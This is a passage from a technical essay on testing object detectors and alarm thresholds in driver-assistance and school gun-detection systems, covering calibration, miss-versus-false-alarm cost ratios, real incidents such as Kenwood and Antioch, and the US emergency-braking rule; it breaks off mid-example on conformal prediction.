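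In later studies of complete driving systems, some scores from recordings predicted simulated driving much better than others. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the match was even weaker than earlier work had suggested, but giving more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain improved the correlation by 13% in the CARLA simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between how far a system's planned path was from the recorded one and how well the system drove in simulation. A score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which checks planned paths for collisions and progress among other things, ranked eight systems much as simulated driving did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. However, the system it ranked third came fifth in simulation.

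Simulation took Schreier and colleagues three days per detector, compared with about four minutes for the scores. It also tests the detector together with one planner, so a cautious planner can hide a detector's faults. That is acceptable if the production car will use the same planner. It makes sense to use the fast scores first to find suspicious recordings, then simulate those situations with the real planner, and finally repeat the worst of them on a track.

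### Five detectors and a stop sign

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a different approach that ties the confidence required of a detector to the car's stopping distance. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA driving simulator to simulate a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They gave its camera images to five detectors, all trained on the same collection of everyday photographs.

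At each distance, the researchers recorded the five detectors' confidence scores for the stop sign, replaced any below 0.20 with zero, and calculated the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much the scores vary between detectors. If four scores are 0.9 and the fifth is zero, the mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.36. To pass, the mean had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the stopping distance on a dry road, and then stay at or above that level.

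The detectors can agree and still be wrong, because the standard deviation is zero if all five miss the sign. For example, on one of the study's two drives with a real car, at 25 mph and with a person standing partly in front of the sign, the mean was about zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and the detectors agreed almost perfectly.

The first set of simulations had 972 runs, combining three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. The second had 1,056 runs with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction. Fog and a low sun, including night, were the most damaging weather settings. The table shows six of the failed runs.

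| Stop sign | Weather and light | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Lasting confidence of 0.75 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly behind an ambulance | Clear day | About 0 | 13.6 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Night, heavy rain | About 0 | 12.6 m |
| Partly behind an ambulance | Night, heavy cloud, some rain and fog | About 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Partly behind a tree | Dusk, full cloud, maximum rain, fog set to 57% | 0.70 | About 8 m |
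| Altered colour and texture | Clear day | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered colour and texture | Low sun, fog set to 71% | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

The runs that combined extreme conditions failed, but the ambulance caused most of the delay in the three runs that included it. On a clear day, it delayed lasting confidence until 13.6 metres, and adding night, cloud, rain and fog shortened that distance by only about two metres. The run with a tree and maximum rain nearly passed at the stopping distance. Its more serious fault came later, when the mean rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres and then fell back.

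The test was too easy in heavy rain because it used the dry-road stopping distance for every run. The paper's own formula gives about 51 metres on wet asphalt. A system that reached 0.75 at 30 metres in heavy rain would have passed, even though the vehicle could not have stopped in time.

The test may have been too hard in other respects. CARLA's images are not photorealistic, and its weather is simplified. The detectors had not been trained on such images, so some failures may be due to the artificial look of the scene. But CARLA's cameras also leave out the blur that real cameras produce at speed, which would make the test easier. CARLA gives fog as a percentage rather than as visibility in metres.

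Vassilev and colleagues say that many runs passed but give no overall failure rate. Such a rate would mean little, because they took the mix of conditions from a grid rather than from real traffic. Their two real drives support the finding that a partly hidden sign can delay detection. They describe no fog or heavy rain on either drive, so only simulation supports the weather results.

### Calibration

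Averaging five detectors' confidences makes sense only if a confidence of 0.75 means about the same for each detector. To check one detector's calibration, the tester sorts its reports into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of reports that were right. The counts below are invented.

| Confidence | Reports | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all reports |
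|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 400 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to 0.11, the expected calibration error. This means that the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of reports, is 11 percentage points. In the top bin, where a car is most likely to brake, the gap is 30 points, but that bin holds only a tenth of the reports, so it adds just 3 points to the average.

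Adding low-confidence reports can also lower the total calibration error. Suppose the detector adds 9,000 reports with a confidence of 0.01, of which 1% are right. Their confidence matches their accuracy, so the calibration error drops from 0.11 to 0.011, although the reports that matter are as overconfident as before. The calculation also leaves out misses, so a detector that finds one pedestrian in ten can be perfectly calibrated on the few it reports.

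Both weaknesses affect the evidence on bad weather. Mahin and colleagues trained detectors on clear daytime scenes from one dataset and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from ACDC. The table gives the loss in average precision at night and the calibration error in three conditions.

| Detector | Loss at night | Calibration error, clear | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 58% | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
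| YOLO11m | 54% | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 0.202 | 0.284 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 63% | 0.438 | 0.548 | 0.579 |

Faster R-CNN and DETR were poorly calibrated in clear weather and became worse in rain and at night. DETR's average precision was only 0.28 even in clear weather, so its training may partly explain its results. The two YOLO detectors appear to stay calibrated while losing more than half their average precision. Mahin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the YOLO detectors' confidence is more reliable. They may be right, but a large number of low-confidence detections would produce the same result, and they don't state the lowest confidence they included. Separate figures for high-confidence detections would settle the question, but they don't publish any.

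Moving from simulated to real images can also harm calibration. *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) found that a detector trained on simulated images was poorly calibrated on images of real streets, while one trained on real streets was much better calibrated.

Correcting confidence after training takes little work and is effective under familiar conditions. One method, isotonic regression, replaces each confidence with the share of correct reports observed at that level, without changing their order. In the invented example, 0.9 would become about 0.6. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) reports that Kuzucu and colleagues found this step beat a detector specially trained for good calibration by more than 7 points. But a correction fitted by day uses the daytime share of correct reports, which may differ at night. Testers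 should therefore check calibration separately for each light and weather condition, show the highest-confidence bins, and print recall beside them.

### Scoring whole encounters

Suppose detectors C and D each process 100 approaches to a pedestrian, with 100 frames per approach, and each detects her in 9,000 of the 10,000 frames, for the same recall of 90%. Detector C misses her in ten scattered frames of every approach, and the tracking software fills the gaps. Detector D detects her in every frame of 90 approaches but in no frame of the other ten, so a car using it would hit her in those ten.

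In one recording that Kaul and colleagues examined, a detector missed a vehicle in the lane ahead for about 16 seconds. A short lapse can also matter if it comes at the wrong moment. On NIST's real drive at 10 mph, the mean confidence was above 0.75 from 28 metres, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres, and recovered at about 7 metres. A planner that had begun to brake might have stopped braking when the confidence fell.

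False alarms also do more harm the longer they last. Kaul and colleagues multiply the duration of a false object by the average braking it would require. One that lasted 12 seconds and required 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s, while one that lasted 1.5 seconds and required 6.4 m/s² scored 9.5 m/s. The scores, which reached 200 m/s (720 km/h), are useful for ranking but are not real losses of speed, because the recorded car never braked.

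This way of counting can reverse the ranking of two systems. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT reported fewer false cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its false cars lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total. A third system, BEVFusion, had less than a tenth as many false cars but the highest number of critical misses, 919 compared with AB3DMOT's 696. All three used the same confidence cut-off, which may suit one better than another, and the order of AB3DMOT and CenterPoint changed on the second dataset.

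To score encounters, the tester first defines when one begins and ends, for example from twice the stopping distance until the car has passed the object. For each real object, the tester records the distance from which detection stays stable and works out what would follow. If that distance R is too short for the car to stop but leaves time to brake, the impact speed is

√(v² − 2a(R − vt)).

A car travelling at 50 km/h, with a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², needs 30 metres to stop. If stable detection of a pedestrian begins at 25 metres, the car hits her at 28 km/h. If it begins at 20 metres, the car hits her at 39 km/h, and below 14 metres it hits her before it starts to brake. The report should list the impact speed for every failed encounter.

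Two scoring rules can distort the result. Kaul and colleagues count a detection as a match only if its centre is within two metres of the real object's, so a car reported 2.1 metres off counts as missed even if the planner could have handled the error. Such cases belong in a separate column for position errors. Their method also counts a false object that vanishes and returns under a new track number as two short errors. Joining false reports that reappear in the same place prevents a flickering tracker from scoring better than a steady one.

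## Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold prevents some collisions but causes more needless braking. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one miss. A short formula can then express that judgement as a number.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that a hazard is present, C_miss the cost of doing nothing when it is, and C_false the cost of acting when it isn't. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting then costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and doing nothing costs p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

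p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to express either in money.

| Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1/2 = 50% |
| 1:100 | 1/101, about 1% |
| 1:1,000 | 1/1,001, about 0.1% |

At 1:1,000, the system should act even when it will be wrong 99 times out of 100. This seems absurd for emergency braking, partly because the formula treats each decision as final, while a car gets a new picture a fraction of a second later. If the car still has distance to spare, waiting does almost no harm and may remove the doubt, so the formula applies in full only at the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe began after that moment had passed.

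Acting often prevents only part of the harm. If it prevents a share e, the threshold for acting becomes C_false / (C_false + e × C_miss). If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and braking late prevents only 5% of the harm, the threshold rises from 1% to 1/(1 + 5), or 17%.

A car can also slow down before it brakes hard, but a system with a single threshold doesn't have this option. Suppose, with invented figures, that hitting a pedestrian does 1,000 units of harm, slowing needlessly does 1 and a needless emergency stop does 50. Suppose also that slowing prevents half the harm of a collision and an emergency stop prevents all of it. Slowing is then better than doing nothing once the probability that a pedestrian is ahead exceeds 0.2%, and an emergency stop is better than slowing above about 9%.

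### What poor calibration does

The formula needs the true probability, but a detector supplies only its confidence. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 100, and a detector gives a confidence of 0.005 to a blurred shape that is in fact a person 5% of the time. The car doesn't brake, and the average harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with 0.95 if it had braked. If the detector instead reports 0.05 when the true probability is 0.5%, the car brakes, and the average harm is about 1, compared with 0.5 if it hadn't. The same tenfold error therefore adds about 4 units of harm when the detector underestimates the risk and about 0.5 when it overestimates it.

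Poor calibration does no harm when a detector's confidence and its actual accuracy fall on the same side of the threshold for acting. The hypothetical detector in the previous section was right in 60% of its reports, with an average confidence of 0.9. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so acting on those reports is still correct. If a false alarm were three times as bad as a miss, the threshold would be 75%, and acting on the reports would do twice as much harm as ignoring them.

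Very low thresholds are hard to check. A tester needs about 10,000 cases with a true hazard probability of 0.1% to see ten hazards. The software may also discard low confidence scores before the threshold is applied. NIST's stop-sign test set every confidence below 0.20 to zero, and a car that did the same could not apply any threshold below 20%. If its confidences were calibrated, the car could weight a miss at most four times as heavily as a false alarm.

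### Why most alerts can be false

The formula can also compare the two settings of the hypothetical gun detector in the first section. Lowering its threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 found 20 more guns and added 40 false alarms, so the lower setting is better if a missed gun is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, which most people would agree it is. But guns appeared in a tenth of those test clips. If they appeared in only one clip in 10,000, the lower setting would add about 2,200 false alarms for each extra gun it found.

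In a large network, the result is mostly determined by the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that contain the thing sought. In an example with invented figures, a city runs gun detection on 5,000 cameras, which record a million clips a day of people carrying something. A visible gun appears in one clip every 100 days, and the detector finds 99% of guns.

| Harmless clips that trigger an alert | False alerts in 100 days | Real alerts in 100 days, on average | Share of alerts that are real |
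|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.99 | 9% |

The detector in the middle row correctly passes 99.999% of harmless clips, which is very good, but 999 of its 1,000 alerts are false. Buyers who see only "99% of guns found" and "99.999% of harmless clips passed" would not guess this.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. On a test set where one clip in ten shows a gun, a calibrated confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the evidence in the clip multiplied them by 36. In a school where one clip in 10,000 shows a gun, the same evidence gives odds of 36 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.4%. The confidence of 0.8, though correct on the supplier's test set, is about 200 times too high in the school.

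An alert that is real one time in 1,000 can still be worth checking, because a check takes someone a minute, but it can't justify sending armed police. Suppose reviewers reject 99% of the false alerts in the middle row and confirm 98% of the real ones. Over 100 days they would send the police to ten harmless people and, on average, to about one with a gun.

Figures from real weapons scanners show the same trade-off. Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reports that a school district in Utica, New York, raised the sensitivity of its Evolv scanners after they missed a knife later used in a stabbing. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the change doubled the rate of false alarms. In a 30-day trial in New York's subway, Evolv scanners found 12 knives and no guns and gave 118 false alarms, a precision of about 9%.

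### Kenwood: a cancelled alert

On October 20, 2025, police officers drew their guns on a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after Omnilert's gun-detection software raised an alert. The student had been holding a bag of crisps, and trained reviewers had already cancelled the alert. The timing comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

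| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

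The review took about two minutes and reached the right answer. The failure came from the copies of the alert sent to other people. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The district says it sends these copies only "for awareness purposes". The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the picture. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

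Omnilert and the inspector general disagree about why the software raised the alert. A company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other issues with the image made it look like a gun. The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the student's hand movement rather than the bag, citing the hand's "position and angle" and an unidentified item extending slightly beyond the fingers near the hip or pocket. Both explanations could be partly right, but they suggest different fixes. If the cause was lighting, the tester should repeat the scene with shiny packaging under different lamps. If it was the hand, matt packaging wouldn't prevent the false alarm, and the test set needs many people holding phones, keys and wallets at hip height.

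The student is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers neither race nor gender and concentrates on a moving object. That reasoning is weak evidence, because a network can have a higher false alarm rate for some people without receiving their race as an input, for example because dark skin and a dark object contrast less in poor light. Only a comparison of false alarm rates for different groups on comparable footage would show whether this software does. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software cannot show.

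The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required alerting the police. That percentage is not the system's precision, because an alert can correctly identify a gun without requiring a call to the police. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of 5,000 alerts showed police officers' own guns, two showed a gun in a student's hand, and staff called the police 40 times. The police were then needed for 0.8% of alerts, while the precision would be 6% for guns and 0.04% for dangerous guns. The 6% figure would overstate the system's usefulness, since an alert about an officer's pistol is correct but useless. Gizmodo reports that at a New York hospital that tried Evolv's scanners, over 85% of alerts were false alarms and another 14% concerned law enforcement officers.

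Kenwood also shows that the harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. This one took up two minutes of the reviewers' time. Sending alerts to other staff only after review would have prevented the police response, but in a real attack it would delay those alerts by a minute or two. School systems send alerts to several people for redundancy, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), presumably so that one absent reviewer can't stop a response. A compromise would be to alert everyone at once but have a cancellation replace the picture on every phone. Similarly, the inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the alert in the same format. The investigators could not confirm that staff had received in-person training, because nobody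 produced attendance records.

### Antioch: a gun out of view

The same product gave no alert for the gun used in the Antioch High School cafeteria shooting of January 2025. Omnilert told WPLN News that its software ran on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria that pointed at a different part of the room. The company believes the gun was hidden until the shooting. The software later detected responding police officers' guns through the cafeteria camera.

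The school district said the shooter was too far from the cameras. Detecting a gun that covers too few pixels requires a closer or sharper camera, while detecting one outside the picture requires another camera. Omnilert, which a wounded student is suing, puts the responsibility on the district because it chose where to install the software. Lowering the alarm threshold would probably not have helped if the gun was too far away, and could not have helped if it was outside the picture, as in the company's account.

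If a detector that found 95% of visible guns ran on only a quarter of a school's cameras, and a gun were equally likely to appear in front of any camera, it would find 24% of the guns that appeared on camera. Running it on every camera would raise this to 95% but would also produce roughly four times as many false alarms. Nashville has since added the software to more cameras and installed Evolv scanners, which can detect hidden guns, in all its middle and high schools.

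### What needless braking costs

When a car brakes for nothing, the danger is that the car behind will hit it. Suppose two cars travel at 100 km/h, one second apart, and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard, the front car is by then 9 m/s (32 km/h) slower, and the gap closes at that rate until the cars collide. If the needless braking lasts only half a second, the front car loses 11 km/h and the driver behind still has 24 metres in which to respond. Limiting how long and how hard a car may brake on weak evidence lowers C_false considerably.

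C_false also varies from moment to moment. If a miss costs 1,000, a needless stop might cost 1 on an empty road and 100 with a lorry close behind, raising the threshold from 0.1% to 9%. A car with rear sensors could make that adjustment, but a pedestrian would then get less protection because another driver was following closely.

Truck drivers have complained most loudly about false alarms. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article on the delay to the US braking rule, reports that the regulator has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in the travel lane. Drivers told regulators that overpass shadows, or guardrails on a bend, had triggered such braking. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan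 highway after its brakes activated falsely. These cases show that false alarms have caused real harm, but 18 complaints don't give a rate without a count of trucks or kilometres, and the magazine represents owner-operators who oppose a braking mandate for trucks.

Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that two Tesla Model 3s stood still in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025 with a driver assistance system engaged. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. The cars may have stopped for something that wasn't there, but a real object, a different fault or a driver's action could also explain a stop. Tesla blacked out the crash narrative and the software version in its reports to the regulator, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether these were false alarms. Without a known cause,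 the crashes can't be used to estimate how often perception systems give false alarms.

### The US emergency-braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) limits both misses and false alarms in new cars and light trucks. The limit on misses is strict. The car must brake by itself without touching the vehicle or pedestrian dummy ahead, according to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online text as of August 2026. Automatic braking must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. The pedestrian tests include darkness of at most 0.2 lux, with low beams and separately with high beams. Testing in darkness matters because 77% of US pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, according to NHTSA's 2024 decision, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic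 Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*.

The limit on false alarms is looser. In the false-activation tests, automatic braking must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking. One test object is a steel plate like those used to cover holes in roadworks, which can confuse a radar. A car passes even if it brakes needlessly at 0.24 g for a second, which slows it by about 8 km/h. The standard sets no limit on false activations per kilometre, and a few runs on a track couldn't measure that rate.

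The test conditions leave out much of what causes false alarms. Test runs may not pass under a bridge or an overhead sign, and nothing except the specified test objects may stand within 7.4 metres of the car's path. The conditions also exclude rain, fog and driving towards a low sun, and the sensors must be clean. Ford told investigators that it had set its cruise control to ignore some stationary vehicles because of signs and overpasses. The tests for misses also have gaps. Tests with a stationary vehicle are run in daylight, at up to 80 km/h without the driver's help or 100 km/h when the driver also brakes. The Ford in Philadelphia hit a stationary car at night at 116 km/h, so a model could pass every test and still fail in that situation.

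Carmakers argue that the ban on contact will itself cause false alarms, because a car that has to stop completely from high speed must start braking early, on weaker evidence. This argument has a physical basis. Moving sideways by 1.8 metres, roughly the width of a car, takes about 0.85 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². At 80 km/h, a driver could therefore still steer round a stopped car from 19 metres away, while stopping at 7 m/s² takes 35 metres. The system has to start braking about 0.7 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve. At 40 km/h, steering and braking both take about 9 metres, so the conflict disappears. MEMA, a suppliers' association, proposed banning contact up to about that speed and requiring a reduction in speed above it.

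NHTSA kept the ban at all test speeds. It replied that swerving works only with a free lane, enough space and a capable driver, and that well-designed systems should not brake falsely. It answered Honda's example of a car parked on the outside of a bend by saying that software can work out the shape of the road. That is true of good software, but the agency set no test for it and said it would monitor complaints instead. Its evidence that the standard was achievable was also thin. Only one of six 2023 models avoided contact at least once in every lead-vehicle test, and in the hardest test it succeeded in only two of five runs. Even five clean runs would rule out only failure rates above 45%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

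NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives a year and gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the carmakers' association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA headlined the announcement *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule.

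NHTSA now says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", citing preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It has also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which would have been useful before 2024. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. By the agency's estimate, the rule would save over 700 lives in two years of full effect. Fewer people would die because of the delay if carmakers improve their systems without a deadline, and nobody has published an estimate of how many people needless braking would hurt.

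### Slowing without stopping

Waymo's recall over flooded roads concerns an empty robotaxi that reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed instead of stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Slowing down for a possible obstacle is sensible if it gives the system time to collect better sensor data and the car stops if the obstacle is still uncertain. Entering deep water more slowly prevents little of the harm, because the car can still lose control. Stopping for every suspected flood also causes problems, because most wet patches are shallow and other drivers on a 40 mph road may not expect a stationary car. The recall report leaves the field for the cause blank. The software may have given deep water too low a probability, or it may have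 had no rule for stopping when the probability stayed high, and these faults need different repairs.

On the same day, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. This reduces the number of dangerous encounters but doesn't change how the software handles them. The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA wrote *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) on May 11.

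### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, carmakers rate each dangerous behaviour on three scales. They seldom write down a cost for a death. Severity runs from 1 for light injuries to 3 for injuries likely to kill. Exposure runs from 1 for very rare driving situations to 4 for those that make up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability is 1 if at least 99% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm, 2 if at least 90% could, and 3 if fewer could. The standard combines the ratings in a table, but adding them up gives the same result: 7 is grade A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, the most demanding. Lower sums call only for ordinary quality control.

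The ratings below are illustrations, and a real team might argue over each of them.

| Behaviour | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless full braking on a motorway with a car close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| The same, limited to half a second | 1 | 4 | 2 | A |
| No braking for a pedestrian whom the driver may also have overlooked | 3 | 2 | 2 | A |
| No braking for a pedestrian, with no driver in the car | 3 | 3 | 3 | C |

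In a supervised car, needless braking gets the top grade and a missed pedestrian the lowest, because the standard gives credit for a driver who can step in. That helps explain why manufacturers have accepted misses to avoid false alarms. The credit is justified only if the driver is paying attention, and in both Philadelphia and Tempe the person at the wheel wasn't watching the road. Without a driver, exposure also rises, since every pedestrian who crosses depends on the software.

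Engineers use a grade to decide how rigorously to develop and check a part. The grade can't be converted into the cost ratio in the threshold formula. It also doesn't apply when a network misses a pedestrian without malfunctioning, a case covered by ISO 21448. Under that standard, engineers also consider severity and controllability, but they don't assign grades from A to D.

### How much risk is acceptable

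ISO 21448 leaves developers to choose a criterion for judging the remaining risk, and the common criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same car. Suppose a braking system fitted to a million cars prevents 12 pedestrian deaths a year but causes two deaths when other vehicles hit a car that brakes needlessly.

The system passes a test of positive risk balance because it prevents more harm than it causes. It also meets the French railway principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. A German railway criterion allows new technology to add at most one death a year per 100,000 people exposed, a twentieth of the lowest natural death rate of any age group. If 1.5 million people ride in these cars, two deaths are 0.13 per 100,000, so the system meets this criterion too.

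British safety law goes further and requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so developers must keep reducing it until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a rear sensor costing 20 euros per car prevented both deaths every year for ten years, it would save 20 lives for 20 million euros. Many governments spend more than a million euros to prevent one road death, so a system without the sensor would fail this requirement.

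A test of positive risk balance requires an estimate of the benefit. School districts can count the false alarms from gun detection systems, but nobody has a good estimate of the systems' benefit yet. The Maryland Center for School Safety found no definitive research showing that weapon detection systems reduce incidents, although seven of the state's 24 school systems reported that theirs had made schools safer.

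### Objections to weighing errors

The formula adds up the harm from errors as if one person suffered it all. But a miss can kill a pedestrian outside the car, while a false alarm endangers the people inside it and behind it. Buyers complain to the dealer about needless braking, but the pedestrians at risk from a miss are not the manufacturer's customers, so a manufacturer that follows complaints will set the threshold too high. At Kenwood, one student suffered nearly all the harm from an error in a system meant to protect everyone. A partial solution is to report the harm to each group separately and cap it before minimising the total. FMVSS 127 does this crudely, with one limit for misses and another for false activations.

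Any alert threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody states it. With calibrated confidences, a threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A school that leaves its gun detector at 0.8 is treating a missed gun as a quarter as bad as a false alarm, which it surely doesn't intend. Working backwards like this is probably the formula's best use. Some people object that a child's death can't be weighed against a child facing drawn guns. The formula needs only a ratio, not a value in money, but the objection still has force where a false alarm violates somebody's rights. One may reasonably hold that police should never point guns at a student because of an unconfirmed alert, however many misses that rule might cause. Such a rule belongs in the procedure rather than in the ratio.

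The most practical objection is that frequent false alarms teach people to ignore alerts, so the harm from errors changes with the threshold. Suppose a sensitive setting finds 95% of guns but sends 50 false alerts a day, and the weary reviewers confirm only 60% of the real ones. The system and its reviewers together then catch 57% of guns. A stricter setting that finds 80%, with one false alert a day and reviewers who confirm 95% of the real ones, catches 76%. These figures are invented, and the true ones will vary by school. The Maryland study warns of reduced vigilance where schools assign screening to staff with other duties. Kenwood's principal made the opposite mistake by taking a cancelled alert too seriously.

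A district can measure the effect by inserting recordings of actors with replica guns among the ordinary alerts, without telling the reviewers which alerts are staged, and counting how many they confirm and how fast. The recordings must go only to reviewers and never to anyone who could send the police. The recall that matters for choosing the threshold is the detector's recall multiplied by the share of recordings the reviewers confirm. The district needs to repeat the test after some months, when the novelty of the system has worn off.

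## Noticing poor sight and falling back safely

A detector may report nothing because the road is clear or because the camera can't see it. Suppose one scene in 100 contains a pedestrian. If the detector finds 99% of pedestrians in clear weather, an empty report lowers the probability that someone is there from 1% to about 0.01%. If it finds only 40% of them in fog, an empty report lowers the probability only to about 0.6%. A car that treats an empty report in fog like one in clear weather therefore underestimates the probability that a pedestrian is there by a factor of about 60.

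Degradation detection should distinguish the two cases. Like any detector, it has misses and false alarms. It also needs a fallback, which is what the system does once it can no longer rely on its perception.

### Checks on the picture

The simplest monitors check how many pixels are saturated, how sharp the edges are, and whether a patch stays the same while everything around it moves, as happens with dirt on a lens. Averages over the whole image can hide a problem in one part of it. With the camera used in earlier examples, a sun patch of 200 by 200 pixels fills only 2% of an image of 1,920 by 1,080, but at 92 metres it obscures a strip of road 9 metres wide. The monitor therefore has to check the part of the image that contains the car's path.

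A camera can also estimate fog from lane markings. The difference in brightness between paint and road shrinks by the factor exp(−βd) over a distance d. If the difference at 40 metres is 40% of the difference at 10 metres, then exp(−30β) = 0.4, β is about 0.031 per metre and the visibility is about 98 metres. The car can make this estimate and slow down before any pedestrian appears. The method fails on worn or snow-covered paint, and headlamps complicate it at night because they light near markings more strongly than far ones.

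However, a clear image does not guarantee that the system will recognize what is in it. In the Philadelphia crash, the signals used to check the Ford's camera for blockage were normal.

### Disagreement and unfamiliar input

Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault that neither shows alone. If the radar keeps detecting moving vehicles that the camera doesn't, the camera may be blind. A single disagreement is weak evidence, since an overpass can cause one. A map provides another check. If the camera can't find a traffic light where the map records one, its view may be poor.

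Several networks can also check each other, but networks trained on the same pictures tend to share weaknesses, as NIST's five detectors did with the partly hidden stop sign. Agreement between a camera and a radar is stronger evidence because they fail in different conditions.

Detectors of unfamiliar input compare a new picture with the training set. A simple detector takes several measurements of each picture, subtracts the training average from each, divides by the standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose sharpness averages 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, and brightness averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A picture with a sharpness of 4 and a brightness of 60 scores 3² + 1² = 10. If the threshold is 9.2, which only 1% of training pictures exceed, the detector flags the picture. Practical detectors use hundreds of measurements from inside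 the network and allow for correlations between them.

The score measures how strange a picture is, which is only loosely related to whether the network gets it wrong. A lorry painted with a jungle scene may raise the alarm although the car detects it well, while a familiar street at dusk may not, even when the network makes mistakes there. The 1% cut-off also flags one ordinary picture in 100. At ten pictures a second, that is a false warning every ten seconds on average, so the software has to wait for several flags in a row before it reacts, and the car keeps moving during that delay.

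### Conformal prediction and changed weather

Conformal prediction converts a network's confidences into a set of possible labels that has a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. The tester starts with labelled pictures that the network has not trained on and gives each a score of 1 minus the confidence in its true label. Suppose there are nine pictures with these scores, from lowest to highest:

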